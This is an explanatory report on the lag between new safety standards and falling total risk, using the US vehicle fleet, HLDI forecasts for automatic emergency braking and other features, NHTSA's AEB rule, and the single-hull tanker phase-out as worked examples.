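# How quickly new safety standards reduce the risk from systems already in use

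## Why does a new safety standard take years to lower total risk?

Most safety standards apply only to what manufacturers build or sell after a set date. For example, a rule that every new car must have a certain kind of brake does not change the hundreds of millions of cars already on the road. Harm falls over years or decades, as owners replace those cars with newer ones.

The installed base is all systems of one kind in use at a given time, whatever their age. A legacy system is one that entered use before a standard applied and does not meet it. The lag is the time between the standard taking effect and total risk falling by a stated share of the reduction the standard can bring. These terms apply to ships, houses and AI models alike. A company that serves an AI model from its own computers can switch it off for everyone in a day. But if the company has published the model's weights (the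 learned numbers that make up the model), anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it, and a standard for new models does not affect that copy. Road vehicles are the easiest place to start, because registration records show when they enter and leave use.

A standard can reach the installed base by replacement, retrofit or withdrawal. Replacement happens when a legacy system reaches the end of its life and one that meets the standard takes its place. A retrofit brings a legacy system up to the newer standard, as when a railway fits better brakes to old wagons. Withdrawal removes a legacy system before its owner would have retired it, for instance because the law sets a deadline.

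A standard that covers only new systems reduces risk only as owners replace their old ones, and they usually decide when to do so for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Capital cycles and the timing of climate change policy*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2002) interviewed decision-makers at leading American firms about when they retire plants and heavy equipment, and found no fixed cycle. Firms closed a plant when its market disappeared or its maintenance became too expensive, and with regular upkeep equipment often lasted decades beyond its rated life. Better technology alone rarely persuaded a firm to scrap something it had already paid for. The researchers acknowledge that nine interviews is a small sample, but their findings suggest that a rated lifetime is a poor guide to when equipment will be retired.

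A system can stay in use after its owner sells it. For this reason, *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a model of passenger transport, ignores the number of owners in its fleet calculation and tracks only how long each vehicle survives. *What Makes You Hold on to That Old Car?* (2022), a study of household vehicle decisions, puts leases at 31% of new-car transactions and suggests that their fixed terms speed the adoption of new kinds of vehicle. That may be true for households that lease, but the cars they return usually go to someone else.

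### Total risk as a sum

For any year t, total risk is a sum over production years:

R(t) = Σᵥ Nᵥ(t) × Eᵥ(t) × Hᵥ(t)

Here v is a production year, and N is the number of systems from that year still in use. E is exposure, or how much each system is used, measured in miles driven, hours flown or requests answered. H is hazard, the expected harm per unit of exposure. If a million cars from one production year are each driven 10,000 miles and cause one serious injury per 10 million miles, that production year adds 1,000 serious injuries to the total.

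Environmental agencies have long calculated vehicle pollution in the same way. *Population and Activity of Onroad Vehicles in MOVES5* (2024) documents the US Environmental Protection Agency's official emissions model, which multiplies emission rates by activity and adds up the results. *Roadmap v2.16 Documentation* describes a model from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, that estimates the number of vehicles in use from sales and survival curves, then applies mileage and energy use per vehicle. Either calculation becomes a risk model when expected injuries replace grams of exhaust.

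The State of Oregon's *Vehicle Stock Forecast* (2026) calculates the count N by adding new entries to the previous stock and subtracting the vehicles that left. The subtraction is the hard part and requires a survival curve, which gives the share of one production year still in use at each age. To build the curve, an analyst can follow a single production year through successive registers, or compare the number of vehicles of each age in one year's register with the number that were new in the corresponding year. Lu (2006), in *Vehicle Survivability and Travel Mileage Schedules*, built curves for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) from a yearly census of registrations, averaging recent production years at each age. Lu lists estimating how new safety equipment phases into the fleet as one use of such a curve.

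Estimating exposure requires separate data because most systems are idle most of the time. Perraut, Le Bihan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Unused power surge compromises U.S. road vehicles sustainability* that American cars run for about an hour a day, or about 4% of the time. Use also falls with age. Lu's curve, fitted to a 2001 national travel survey, gives roughly 14,200 miles for a passenger car in its first year, 11,200 in its tenth and 7,500 in its twentieth.

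Hazard is the factor that a standard changes, and it is the hardest to measure. NHTSA's *The Relationship Between Passenger Vehicle Occupant Injury Outcomes and Vehicle Age* (2020) examined police-reported crashes and found a higher percentage of severe injuries among occupants of older vehicles. According to a separate NHTSA note on fatal crashes, under 30% of occupants of vehicles up to three years old died, compared with around half of those in vehicles aged 18 or more. Both comparisons include only vehicles that crashed, so they don't count the collisions that newer cars avoided. A 2012 NHTSA report modelled both crash avoidance and protection in a crash. Holding human and environmental factors constant, it found that the likelihood of crashing per 100,000 miles had fallen.

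Any estimate of how much replacing old cars lowers risk has to hold the driver constant. *Development of Multi-Variate Fatal Accident Involvement Rates*, an older study of crash statistics, points out that if old cars have more fatal accidents per mile, the difference may be due to the drivers unless similar drivers use old and new cars in similar circumstances. If reckless drivers tend to own old cars, some of the extra risk will remain when they buy new ones, so the crude difference in accident rates overstates what replacement can achieve.

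Suppose a standard cuts hazard by 40%, and half of all miles are now driven in vehicles that meet it. If the old hazard is 1, the average is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Total risk has fallen by 20%, half of what the standard can eventually achieve. The reduction equals the cut in hazard multiplied by the compliant share of exposure, provided that total exposure and the hazard of the old vehicles stay the same. While that share is still small, a standard that makes each new car 40% safer can lower total risk by only a few percent.

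### The American fleet as a worked example

S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025) reports 289 million cars and light trucks in use in the United States, 3 million more than a year earlier. New registrations passed 16 million in 2024, and owners scrapped 4.5% of the fleet, or about 13 million vehicles. The difference matches the fleet's growth.

Suppose a standard takes effect that every new vehicle meets and no older one does. With 289 million vehicles in the fleet and 16 million new ones a year, it would take about 18 years (289 ÷ 16) for the number of new vehicles to equal the size of the fleet. If every vehicle lasted equally long, the oldest eighteenth of the fleet would leave each year, and the share of vehicles that don't meet the standard would fall by the same amount each year, reaching zero after about 18 years.

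At the other extreme, retirement might not depend on age at all, so that new and old vehicles are equally likely to be scrapped. New vehicles would still make up about 5.5% of the fleet each year, so the legacy share would fall to about 0.945 of its previous value every year. Solving 0.945ᵗ = 0.5 gives about 12 years for the share to halve, and 0.945ᵗ = 0.05 gives about 53 years for it to reach 5%. The decline slows because more and more of the scrapped vehicles already meet the standard. Once only a tenth of the fleet is legacy, nine of every ten replacements do nothing to reduce the legacy share.

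Real fleets lie between these extremes. Vasilash, in *Vehicles Keep Rolling Along*, reports early 2026 figures from Experian, a data company that counts American vehicles separately from S&P. Of about 298 million vehicles, 81.5% came from the last 20 model years and 18.5% were older. That older share would be zero if every vehicle lasted 18 years, and almost a third if vehicles were retired regardless of age.

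EPA's survival rates explain the curve's shape. A passenger car's chance of leaving the fleet within the year is 0.3% when it is new, about 4% at age ten and 15% at thirteen, and it levels off near 25% in the car's mid-twenties. While the chance is rising, older cars leave at a higher rate than newer ones, which brings the curve closer to what it would be if all cars lasted equally long. Once the chance levels off, the remaining cars decline by a constant proportion each year, which gives the curve a tail. Multiplying the yearly survival rates together shows that half of cars reach about 15 years and one in twenty reaches 24. For light trucks, the chance of leaving levels off at only 12 to 14%. Half of them reach about 16 years, nearly the same as cars, but one in twenty reaches 34, ten years longer than cars.

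Owners' decisions partly explain why some old vehicles stay in use for so long. *What Makes You Hold on to That Old Car?* finds that the longer a household has kept a vehicle, the more likely it is to go on keeping it. This could be because owners grow attached to their vehicles, or because the vehicles still around after many years are the reliable ones. Either way, some vehicles built before a new standard stay on the road for years, which slows the fall in total risk.

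Data on American cars from the 1970s show this delay. Car makers responded to new federal rules and the oil shock by cutting engine power, and the ratio of power to weight in new cars dropped sharply. The whole fleet took about nine years to show a drop of comparable size, a gap that Perraut and colleagues call the fleet inertia delay. This figure is only a rough guide to the length of the delay, because "comparable size" is a looser measure than a 50% mark and cars of that period had shorter lives than today's.

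Cars last much longer than they did in the 1970s. Figures from the data firm Polk, reproduced by Just Auto, put the scrappage rate for cars at 9.5% in 1970, about twice the present rate for light vehicles. *Vehicle Lifetime and Scrappage Behavior* (Bento, Roth and Zuo, 2018) estimates that the average lifetime of a passenger car rose from 12.2 years in the 1970s to 15.6 in the 2000s. Cars aged 15 or more made up 3% of the total in 1970 and 19% in 2013, according to the US Department of Energy. Scrappage rates between 2015 and 2025 averaged about a fifth below those of the previous 15 years, according to *Low vehicle scrappage rates to fuel aftermarket growth* (2026), in the trade publication aftermarket MATTERS. The average age of an American light vehicle reached 12.9 years, according to Autosphere's *Average Vehicle Age Hits Historic Record of 12.9 Years*, and then 13 for the first time,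 according to a September report in the Korean-language newspaper 헤럴드경제 미주판, *“새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026).

If owners retire 9.5% of the vehicles built before the standard each year, regardless of age, half are gone in seven years. At 4.5%, that takes 15 years, so a rule with the same effect on each new car would take about twice as long to lower total risk by the same amount.

### Share and count

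The legacy share is the fraction of systems in use that do not meet the standard, and the legacy count is the number of those systems. The two can change very differently, and people often quote one when they mean the other.

A hypothetical fleet of 100 old systems causes 100 units of harm a year, one per system. Over several years, 700 new systems join the fleet, each causing 30% as much harm as an old one, and no systems are retired. Old systems fall from 100% of the fleet to 12.5%, and the average system becomes far safer. But total harm rises from 100 units a year to 310, because the old systems still cause 100 and the new ones add 210 (700 × 0.3).

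Whether the standard worked depends on what today's harm is compared with. Without the standard, 800 old machines would have caused 800 units of harm, so it prevented 490. It could have prevented at most 560, if all 800 machines complied, so it has achieved 87.5% of its possible effect. But someone who lives near these machines is exposed to three times as much harm as before. The lag measures progress against what would have happened without the standard, which is the right comparison for judging a rule but tells us little about how safe people are.

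When the number of systems in use grows, the legacy share falls partly because new systems dilute it. Even in the American fleet, which grows by only about 1% a year, the share falls faster than the number of legacy systems. If retirement doesn't depend on age, the share halves in 12 years and the number in 15. The share reaches 5% after 53 years, while the number takes 65 years to fall to 5% of its starting level. For a technology whose installed base doubles every year or two, dilution can account for nearly the whole fall in the share.

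When a fleet shrinks, the pattern reverses, and the number of legacy vehicles falls faster than their share. American buyers have turned from cars to light trucks, and by 2024 two passenger cars were being scrapped for every new one registered, according to S&P Global Mobility. If a fleet of 100 legacy cars loses eight in a year and gains four new ones, the number of legacy cars falls by 8%, but their share falls only to about 96% (92 of 96 cars). The share alone would therefore understate the decline.

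Average age is also a poor guide to how long vehicles last. S&P Global Mobility put the average age of cars at 14.5 years and of light trucks at 11.9, although trucks last longer according to EPA's survival rates. Trucks are younger on average because people have been buying so many new ones.

### The last few percent

Legacy systems differ in how dangerous they are and how heavily they are used, so the last 5% of them don't necessarily cause 5% of the harm. Suppose that, of 100 old machines, 95 cause one unit of harm a year each and five cause 19 units each. The five cause 95 of the 190 total units. If those five are retired last, half the annual harm remains after the other 95 are gone.

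Private cars, by contrast, are mostly driven less as they age, so the risk from cars built before a standard falls slightly sooner than their number does. With Lu's survival and mileage schedules and a fleet of constant size, compliant cars cover half of all miles just under six years after a standard takes effect and make up half of the fleet about ten months later.

The oldest vehicles are driven very little. California had about 540,000 light vehicles aged 45 years or more in 2022, 2.1% of registrations. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) surveyed their owners for *Light-Duty Vehicles of Age 45 Years and Older* and found a median of 300 miles a year and a mean of 786. Lu's figures imply an average of about 12,000 miles a year for a typical car in use, so an antique would need to be about 15 times as hazardous per mile to cause its proportional share of harm. CARB still decided to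 add these vehicles to its emissions model. Their share of total emissions grows as newer vehicles become cleaner. The number of these vehicles is also growing, and CARB expects that to continue until about 2030. In its recent data, more vehicles from a given production year were registered than in the year before, which an ordinary survival curve does not allow.

The problem is more serious for buses and heavy trucks. EPA's rates imply that half of them are still in service after 19 to 20 years, and one in twenty after about 39. Perraut and colleagues note that buses also spend far more hours a day on the road than private cars. In a fleet that includes both, a standard for new vehicles reaches the most heavily used ones last.

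A count of legacy systems also doesn't show where they are, so it is the same for twenty old boilers in empty warehouses as for twenty in schools. Using the count to estimate total risk assumes that harm rises with the number of units in use, which is false for any danger where a single remaining unit is enough to cause the harm.

### How to measure the lag

The length of the lag depends on how it is measured. The time until a standard has delivered 50% of its possible risk reduction describes the bulk of the installed base, while the time to 95% describes the tail. Transport planners have wanted figures like the second for years. *Car Survival in a National Car Fleet* (2010) mentions the expected time until the oldest and most polluting 5, 10 or 15% of cars disappear. Neither figure measures the harm done in the meantime, which is what victims and their families would care about.

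The avoidable harm during the transition is the area under the curve of the legacy share. It can be measured in years, where one year is the harm that the standard would have prevented in a year if every system had met it. If a fleet causes 1,000 serious injuries a year and the standard cuts hazard by 40%, one year of avoidable harm is 400 injuries. If every system lasts exactly 18 years, the total is nine years of avoidable harm, or 3,600 injuries that a fully compliant fleet would not have caused. If systems last 18 years on average but are retired regardless of age, the total is 18 years, or 7,200 injuries.

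The table sets these cases beside EPA's survival rates, for fleets of constant size in which old and new vehicles cover the same distance.

| How vehicles retire | Legacy share halves after | Legacy share reaches 5% after | Avoidable harm accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 18 years | 9 years | 17 years | 9 years' worth |
| EPA rates, passenger cars | 8 years | 19 years | 8 to 9 years' worth |
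| EPA rates, light trucks | 9 years | 28 years | 11 years' worth |
| At the same rate at every age | 12 years | 53 years | 18 years' worth |

Cars reach the 50% mark a little sooner than the fleet in the top row because their average life, based on EPA's rates, is just under 16 years rather than 18. Cars and light trucks reach the 50% mark about a year apart but the 5% mark nine years apart, so comparing two standards only by their time to 50% misses most of the difference between them.

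The accumulated harm in years, shown in the last column, equals the average age of the systems in use if the installed base stays the same size and the pattern of retirement is stable. A regulator can therefore make a rough estimate from a published average age, without survival curves. S&P Global Mobility's average of 12.8 years falls between the two extreme cases of nine and 18 years, and would mean about 5,100 injuries in the example above.

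The shortcut also shows that the table's car row is too optimistic for today's fleet. EPA's rates would give cars an average age of eight or nine years if the fleet were steady, but the actual average is 14.5. Few new cars are coming in, and recent scrappage has been low. For light trucks, the two figures are close, at 11 and 11.9 years. EPA acknowledges that its survival rates come from a single snapshot, and its modellers scale them up or down each year to match actual sales and vehicle numbers.

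Delay also limits what a retrofit can achieve, because a retrofit prevents only future harm. An operator might finish upgrading its remaining legacy vehicles on the day when half the fleet meets the standard. If all vehicles last 18 years, that day comes in year nine, when three-quarters of the avoidable harm has already happened. If vehicles retire at the same rate at every age, it comes in year 12, with half of the harm still to come. The longer the remaining old systems would stay in use, the more harm a retrofit can prevent, even after most old systems have gone.

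## How long does a safety feature take to spread through road vehicles?

Once nearly every new American vehicle has a safety feature, it takes another 22 or 23 years for 95% of vehicles on the road to have it. This estimate comes from forecasts by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which collects insurance data on vehicles. Its *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) covers a dozen features, including rear cameras, stability control and automatic brakes.

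### How HLDI makes its forecasts

HLDI keeps a catalogue showing whether a feature was standard, optional or unavailable on each make and series in each model year. It finds how common the feature was in past years by matching the catalogue to S&P Global's counts of registered vehicles, which go back to 1976.

To forecast later years, HLDI estimates how many vehicles will enter and leave the fleet. For vehicles entering, it averages new registrations over five recent years, leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic, and adds 0.7% a year, the average growth over three decades. For vehicles leaving, it uses an attrition rate, the percentage by which a model year's registrations fall each year. It averages 30 years of data to get a rate for each vehicle age, then lowers the rate by 0.19% for each successive model year because vehicles have been lasting longer.

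Finally, HLDI uses a regression to predict how common the feature will be in future years. Its only inputs are calendar year and model year, so HLDI doesn't have to guess which makes will sell well or which manufacturers will adopt a feature early. The regression fits an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, so the choice of curve partly determines how long the last few percent are predicted to take. HLDI acknowledges that nobody knows how a feature will spread through the last 5% of vehicles, because no feature has yet reached them all. Collectors may keep some old cars indefinitely. The forecast also leaves out vehicles more than about 40 years old, so it slightly overstates how common the feature will be.

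HLDI distinguishes vehicles on which a feature was "available" from those "equipped" with it. Automatic emergency braking was standard on 20.6% of vehicles registered in 2023 and optional on another 15.7%, so it was available on 36.3%. But many buyers had declined the option, and HLDI estimated that only 27.5% of vehicles had the feature. The gap was proportionally wider for adaptive cruise control with lane centering, which was available on 12% of vehicles but present on only 5%.

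HLDI used data from thirteen manufacturers to estimate how often buyers chose each option. For other manufacturers' vehicles, it used the rates for vehicles of similar age, size, class and price, or a cruder estimate where it lacked that detail. When only equipped vehicles are counted, a feature reaches half the fleet one to five years later.

### From the first car to 95% of the fleet

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to help a driver keep control in a skid. It first appeared in model year 1995. By model year 2004, 37% of vehicle series offered it, but only 7% of registered vehicles were of a series and model year that offered it. The United States required it on new light vehicles from September 2011. Twelve years later, it was available on 80% of registered vehicles, and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) predicts 95% in 2034. These figures include all vehicles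 on which stability control was optional, because HLDI had no data on how many buyers chose it. The share of vehicles that have it is therefore somewhat lower.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) uses sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't, or brakes harder if the driver brakes too gently. Manufacturers introduced it in model year 2006. In 2015, it was available on about 4% of registered vehicles. By 2023, 28% had it, and the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) forecast in 2024 that the share would reach 51% in 2028 and 95% in 2045. The National Safety Council reports that HLDI's 2025 update puts the share at 55% in 2029. In both forecasts, AEB reaches half of all vehicles more than 20 years after its introduction.

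The table shows HLDI's 2024 forecasts for five features. The third column gives the date when a law or an industry pledge put the feature on nearly all new vehicles.

| Feature | First model year | On nearly all new vehicles from | Share of fleet in 2023 | Reaches 95% of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | September 2011 (law) | 80% (available) | 2034 |
| Rear cameras | 2002 | May 2018 (law) | 57% | 2040 |
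| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | September 2022 (pledge) | 28% | 2045 |
| Rear automatic braking | 2013 | No date set | 7% | 2050 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | No date set | 7% | After 2050 |

For the first three features, the interval between the third column and the last is 23, 22 and 23 years. HLDI used the same attrition rates for all three, so the close match is not independent confirmation. But the intervals all fall between the 19 years for cars and 28 years for light trucks calculated from EPA's survival rates. Each of these three features was already on many vehicles when the law took effect, and the interval would be longer for a feature that no vehicle had by then.

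Without a law or a pledge, a feature may never reach most vehicles. Curve-adaptive headlights, which swivel as the driver steers, were standard on fewer vehicle series in model year 2020 than in 2015. This may be because ordinary LED headlights could earn the top IIHS rating without swivelling.

Crash-test ratings also raise standards slowly. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* found that 23 years after IIHS introduced its moderate overlap frontal crash test, only 64% of the American fleet had a good rating. Stability control should reach 95% in the same time after its legal deadline. This comparison favours the law, because many new vehicles had stability control before 2011, whereas manufacturers had to redesign vehicles to do well in the new test. But NHTSA's own ratings programme for new cars had the same problem. When it encouraged stability control and rear cameras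 but the law didn't yet require them, only about 70% of vehicles had either one, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*.

### How accurate have the forecasts been?

In 2017, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) expected about 5% of registered vehicles to have automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2021. The actual share must have been at least three times as high. It reached 28% in 2023, and new vehicles make up only about 5.5% of the fleet each year, so even if all of them had AEB, the share could have risen by only about 11 percentage points in two years. It must therefore have been at least 16% in 2021. HLDI probably underestimated how quickly manufacturers would make AEB standard. Less than 1% of vehicles had it in 2016, so HLDI had little past growth to judge from.

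HLDI's long-term forecasts barely changed between 2017 and 2024. In 2017 it predicted that AEB would reach 95% of vehicles in 2045, according to the trade publication Automotive Fleet, and it still predicted 2045 in its 2024 edition. Over the same period, it moved its date for rear cameras from 2039 to 2040 and for rear parking sensors from 2041 to 2043. Vehicles may have stayed in use longer than HLDI had expected, offsetting the faster adoption in new models. The average age of an American passenger vehicle has risen by about 10% in a decade, according to the National Safety Council.

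How quickly manufacturers adopt a feature matters most in the early years, when the feature is still rare. The date when 95% of vehicles on the road have it depends much more on how long owners keep the last vehicles built without it.

HLDI has also found that vehicles with stability control stay in the fleet longer than those without it. This may be because fewer of them are in serious crashes, though differences in owners and models may also contribute. Their longer life raises the share of vehicles with stability control but delays the spread of the next feature, because owners buy new vehicles less often. HLDI left this effect out of its forecasts after tests showed that small changes in attrition made little difference.

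### A voluntary pledge and a federal rule

In March 2016, 20 manufacturers that together sold more than 99% of new light vehicles in the United States promised to make automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard by September 2022. IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that all 20 met the target of fitting AEB to at least 95% of vehicles weighing up to 8,500 pounds in the production year that began that month. General Motors went from 73% to 98% in the final year, and Porsche from 70% to 96%.

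The pledge gave manufacturers longer to equip heavier vehicles. By late 2023, General Motors had fitted AEB to only 6% of its vehicles between 8,500 and 10,000 pounds, while Ford had fitted it to 78%. Large pickups also tend to stay in use for a long time, so those built without AEB will be among the last to leave the road.

The performance standard was also low. A system qualified if it slowed the vehicle by 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, or by five in both tests, even if it didn't prevent the collision. One reason NHTSA gave for replacing the pledge with a rule was that the great majority of deaths and injuries occur above 25 miles per hour.

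NHTSA issued that rule in 2024. It requires new vehicles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. They must also detect pedestrians by day and in the dark. Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen more than 24,000 injuries a year.

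The car industry's trade group challenged the automatic emergency braking rule in court in January 2025, and the court has paused the case while the government reviews the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. Despite its title, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposal, which is open for public comment for 60 days after publication. The main legal deadline remains 2029 unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

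NHTSA argues for waiting because AEB has improved more slowly than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also concerned that manufacturers might be unable to certify some vehicles in time and would then be barred from selling them, according to the proposal as quoted in Land Line, a magazine for truckers.

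Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That doesn't answer NHTSA's concern, because the 90% includes systems that fall well short of the rule. A stronger argument is that NHTSA itself judged the higher standard practicable in 2024, because many 2019 and 2020 models had repeatedly avoided collisions in tests at speeds above those in its existing procedures.

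The delay would affect road safety for much longer than two years, because vehicles built between the old deadline and the new one could lack a compliant system for as long as they stay in use. A two-year delay adds two years' worth of avoidable harm, however fast the fleet turns over. If NHTSA's figure of 362 lives saved a year applies to a fleet in which every vehicle complies, the delay would lead to about 720 more deaths over the following decades. The number would be lower if manufacturers comply early, or if the systems they could have built by 2029 would have worked poorly.

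HLDI's date of 2045 applies to AEB of any kind. If compliant systems take the same 22 or 23 years after the deadline, they will reach 95% of vehicles in 2051 or 2052 under the present deadline, and in 2053 or 2054 under the proposed one.

### How much harm does the spread prevent?

IIHS research found that AEB combined with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by half. If vehicles with and without it cover the same distance, the reduction across the fleet is half the share of vehicles that have it. Based on HLDI's figures for that share, the reduction would be about 14% in 2023, 25% in 2028 and 47% in 2045, compared with a fleet without it.

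The effect on deaths is smaller, because rear-end crashes are common but seldom fatal. In 2019, NHTSA counted nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles. These caused 1,798 deaths, about 5% of all road deaths that year, while pedestrians made up 17%, or 6,272 deaths. IIHS estimates that AEB with pedestrian detection cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. But 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, when the technology works less well.

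Insurance claims cover a wider range of crashes. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* reports that HLDI found 13% fewer property damage claims for vehicles with basic AEB, and that adding several other features brought the reduction to as much as 39%. HLDI studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), so the figures may not hold for other makes. The study also found that updated versions of the systems worked better. Research published by MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, combined police crash reports with manufacturers' equipment records and similarly found larger reductions in injury crashes for AEB on newer models.

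HLDI's forecasts count a 2015 system and a 2023 system as the same feature. If newer versions prevent more crashes, 95% of vehicles will have AEB well before the fleet gets 95% of the benefit the best systems offer. In the risk formula, hazard still depends on the production year, even among vehicles that have the feature.

The effect of any single feature is also hard to separate from everything else that changes with a vehicle's age. In NHTSA's figures on fatal crashes, a larger share of occupants die in old vehicles than in new ones. But a typical car from 2004 has no AEB or rear camera, probably lacks stability control, and may have a weaker structure than a modern car. The difference therefore reflects many improvements combined, as well as who drives old cars and how, so it is a poor estimate of what a rule on one feature would achieve.

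National death totals are also a poor measure of a single feature's effect. According to Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 39,254 people died in American motor vehicle crashes in 2024, over 21% more than in 2011. Stability control spread through the fleet over the same period. Deaths might have risen further without it, but the totals alone aren't enough to establish that.

Deaths can also fall faster than new vehicles alone would explain. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on the roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than the year before. If new vehicles make up 5.5% of the fleet and each is 40% safer than the vehicle it replaces, one year of replacement lowers deaths by 2 or 3%, even allowing for the extra miles driven in new cars. Most of the fall in 2025 must have had other causes. Axios notes that deaths rose sharply during the pandemic, mostly because people drove more dangerously, so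 a return to safer driving may explain part of the fall.

### A projection to 2050

In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Naumann and colleagues (2023) projected how many deaths driver assistance would prevent in the United States from 2021 to 2050. They identified the technologies likely to be available, estimated how well each would prevent different kinds of crash, and modelled how they would spread and improve. They then combined these estimates year by year.

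The National Safety Council reports that, in the study's most likely scenario, driver assistance prevents 249,400 deaths and about 14.1 million nonfatal injuries over the 30 years. The most pessimistic scenario gives 152,100 deaths prevented and the most optimistic gives 298,300, about twice as many, so even the 30-year total is uncertain.

In the most likely scenario, the number of people killed each year still stays roughly level, and injuries rise slightly. Deaths prevented are measured against a future without the technology, so if prevention increases every year while actual deaths stay level, deaths in that imagined future must be rising. Growth in population and driving would have this effect, with the extra miles offsetting the improved safety of each mile.

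By a rough calculation, steady growth in driving could cancel out the whole benefit in the annual totals. Preventing 249,400 deaths over 30 years means preventing an average of about 8,300 a year. If the annual number prevented starts near zero and rises in a straight line, it reaches about 16,600 by 2050. For actual deaths to stay at 39,000 a year, deaths without the technology would have to rise to nearly 56,000, or by about 1.2% a year.

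A straight-line estimate probably overstates the benefit in the early years, because few vehicles had the newer technologies in 2021. Vehicles are replaced slowly, so much of the benefit doesn't arrive until the 2040s.

### Cars that leave the country

HLDI's attrition rates come from American registrations, so they include exported cars as well as scrapped ones. An exported car no longer adds to risk on American roads, but someone may drive it abroad for years. If 100 cars without AEB leave the American register and ten of them go abroad, the number still in use falls by 100 in America but by only 90 worldwide.

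A country that imports used cars gets the exporting country's safety standards after a delay. Suppose a country buys all its cars from the United States when they are ten years old. American law has required stability control on new light vehicles since September 2011, so the country's imports would all have had it only from late 2021. Automatic emergency braking became nearly universal on new American cars in the year after September 2022 and would be nearly universal among the imports about ten years later. The country would then still have to replace the older cars already on its roads. If owners there also keep cars longer than Americans do, the country's lag behind the United States would be longer by the time 95% of its cars had the feature than it was at the start.

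The importing country could shorten the delay by refusing older cars or those without a given feature. Such a rule wouldn't affect vehicles already on its roads. It could also raise the price of replacements, which might lead owners to keep the cars they have.

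## How much faster do phase-outs and retrofits work in transport?

A phase-out requires owners to withdraw older systems by a set date. It speeds up the last replacements more than the early ones. Double hulls took nine or ten years to reach half of the world's oil tanker capacity, slightly longer than a rule that applied only to new cars would take to reach half of the American car fleet. But they reached about 95% of tanker capacity in under 18 years, even though a tanker can run for 25 or 30.

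### Single-hull oil tankers

A double-hull tanker has two layers of steel between its oil and the sea instead of a single-hull tanker's one, with a space between them, so a collision or grounding can tear the outer layer without releasing the oil. After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required double hulls on new tankers and barred existing single-hull tankers from American trade once they reached set ages.

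MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, followed in 1992. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for it, describes the rules in *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*. Tankers ordered after 6 July 1993 needed a double hull or an approved alternative if their deadweight, the weight a ship can carry, was 5,000 tons or more. From 1995, a second programme required existing ships to convert or leave service at a set age of up to 30 years.

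The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) notes that the American law did not force any tanker to retire, because a banned ship could still carry oil between other countries. MARPOL closed off those routes, but its age limit was generally 30 years, compared with 25 under the American law. MARPOL also let the oldest designs continue from age 25 to 30 if they carried less oil, which lowers the pressure in the tanks and so reduces the outflow if the hull breaks. The Council calculated that this option could keep nearly 90 million deadweight tons available in 2003, equal to about a third of the fleet at the time of its study.

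Under the original limit, a single-hull tanker ordered in early 1993 and delivered two years later could have traded until 2025. Two accidents led to earlier deadlines. After one of them, the breakup of the Erika off France in December 1999, IMO agreed a faster timetable in April 2001. Under that timetable, the last single-hull tankers would have to stop trading by 2015, according to Steamship Mutual (2003), a shipowners' insurer.

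The Prestige then sank off Spain in November 2002 with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. Spain passed its own entry ban, and the European Union followed in July 2003. According to a European Parliament (2003) summary, the EU law barred single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports from October 2003. It also immediately excluded tankers more than 23 years old, as the Erika and the Prestige both were. In December 2003, IMO brought forward the final phase-out date for the oldest category of tankers from 2007 to 2005, and for the others from 2015 to 2010, as MarineLink reported.

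The country where a ship was registered could still make an exception and let it trade until 2015 or its 25th birthday, whichever came first, if it passed a special inspection. *Tanker supply until 2015* (Ranheim, 2009), a presentation for the tanker owners' association INTERTANKO, lists Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register ships from all over the world, among the countries willing to allow this. The European Union, China, Australia and South Korea were not willing. A shipowner with Panama's permission therefore still had to find ports that would admit the ship.

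In Ranheim's figures, double hulls rose from 6% of tanker capacity in 1991 to 22% in 1997, 51% at the end of 2002 and 84% at the end of 2008. As the deadline approached, the number of single-hull ships among the very largest tankers fell from 96 in January 2009 to 36 in 2010, according to PortNews (2010). UNCTAD's *Review of Maritime Transport 2011* (2011), from the UN's trade and development body, estimates that about 26 million deadweight tons of single-hull tankers, or 5.5% of the tanker fleet, were still active in early 2011. Most worked in developing countries, for example between Indonesian ports or carrying Saudi oil to India and Egypt.

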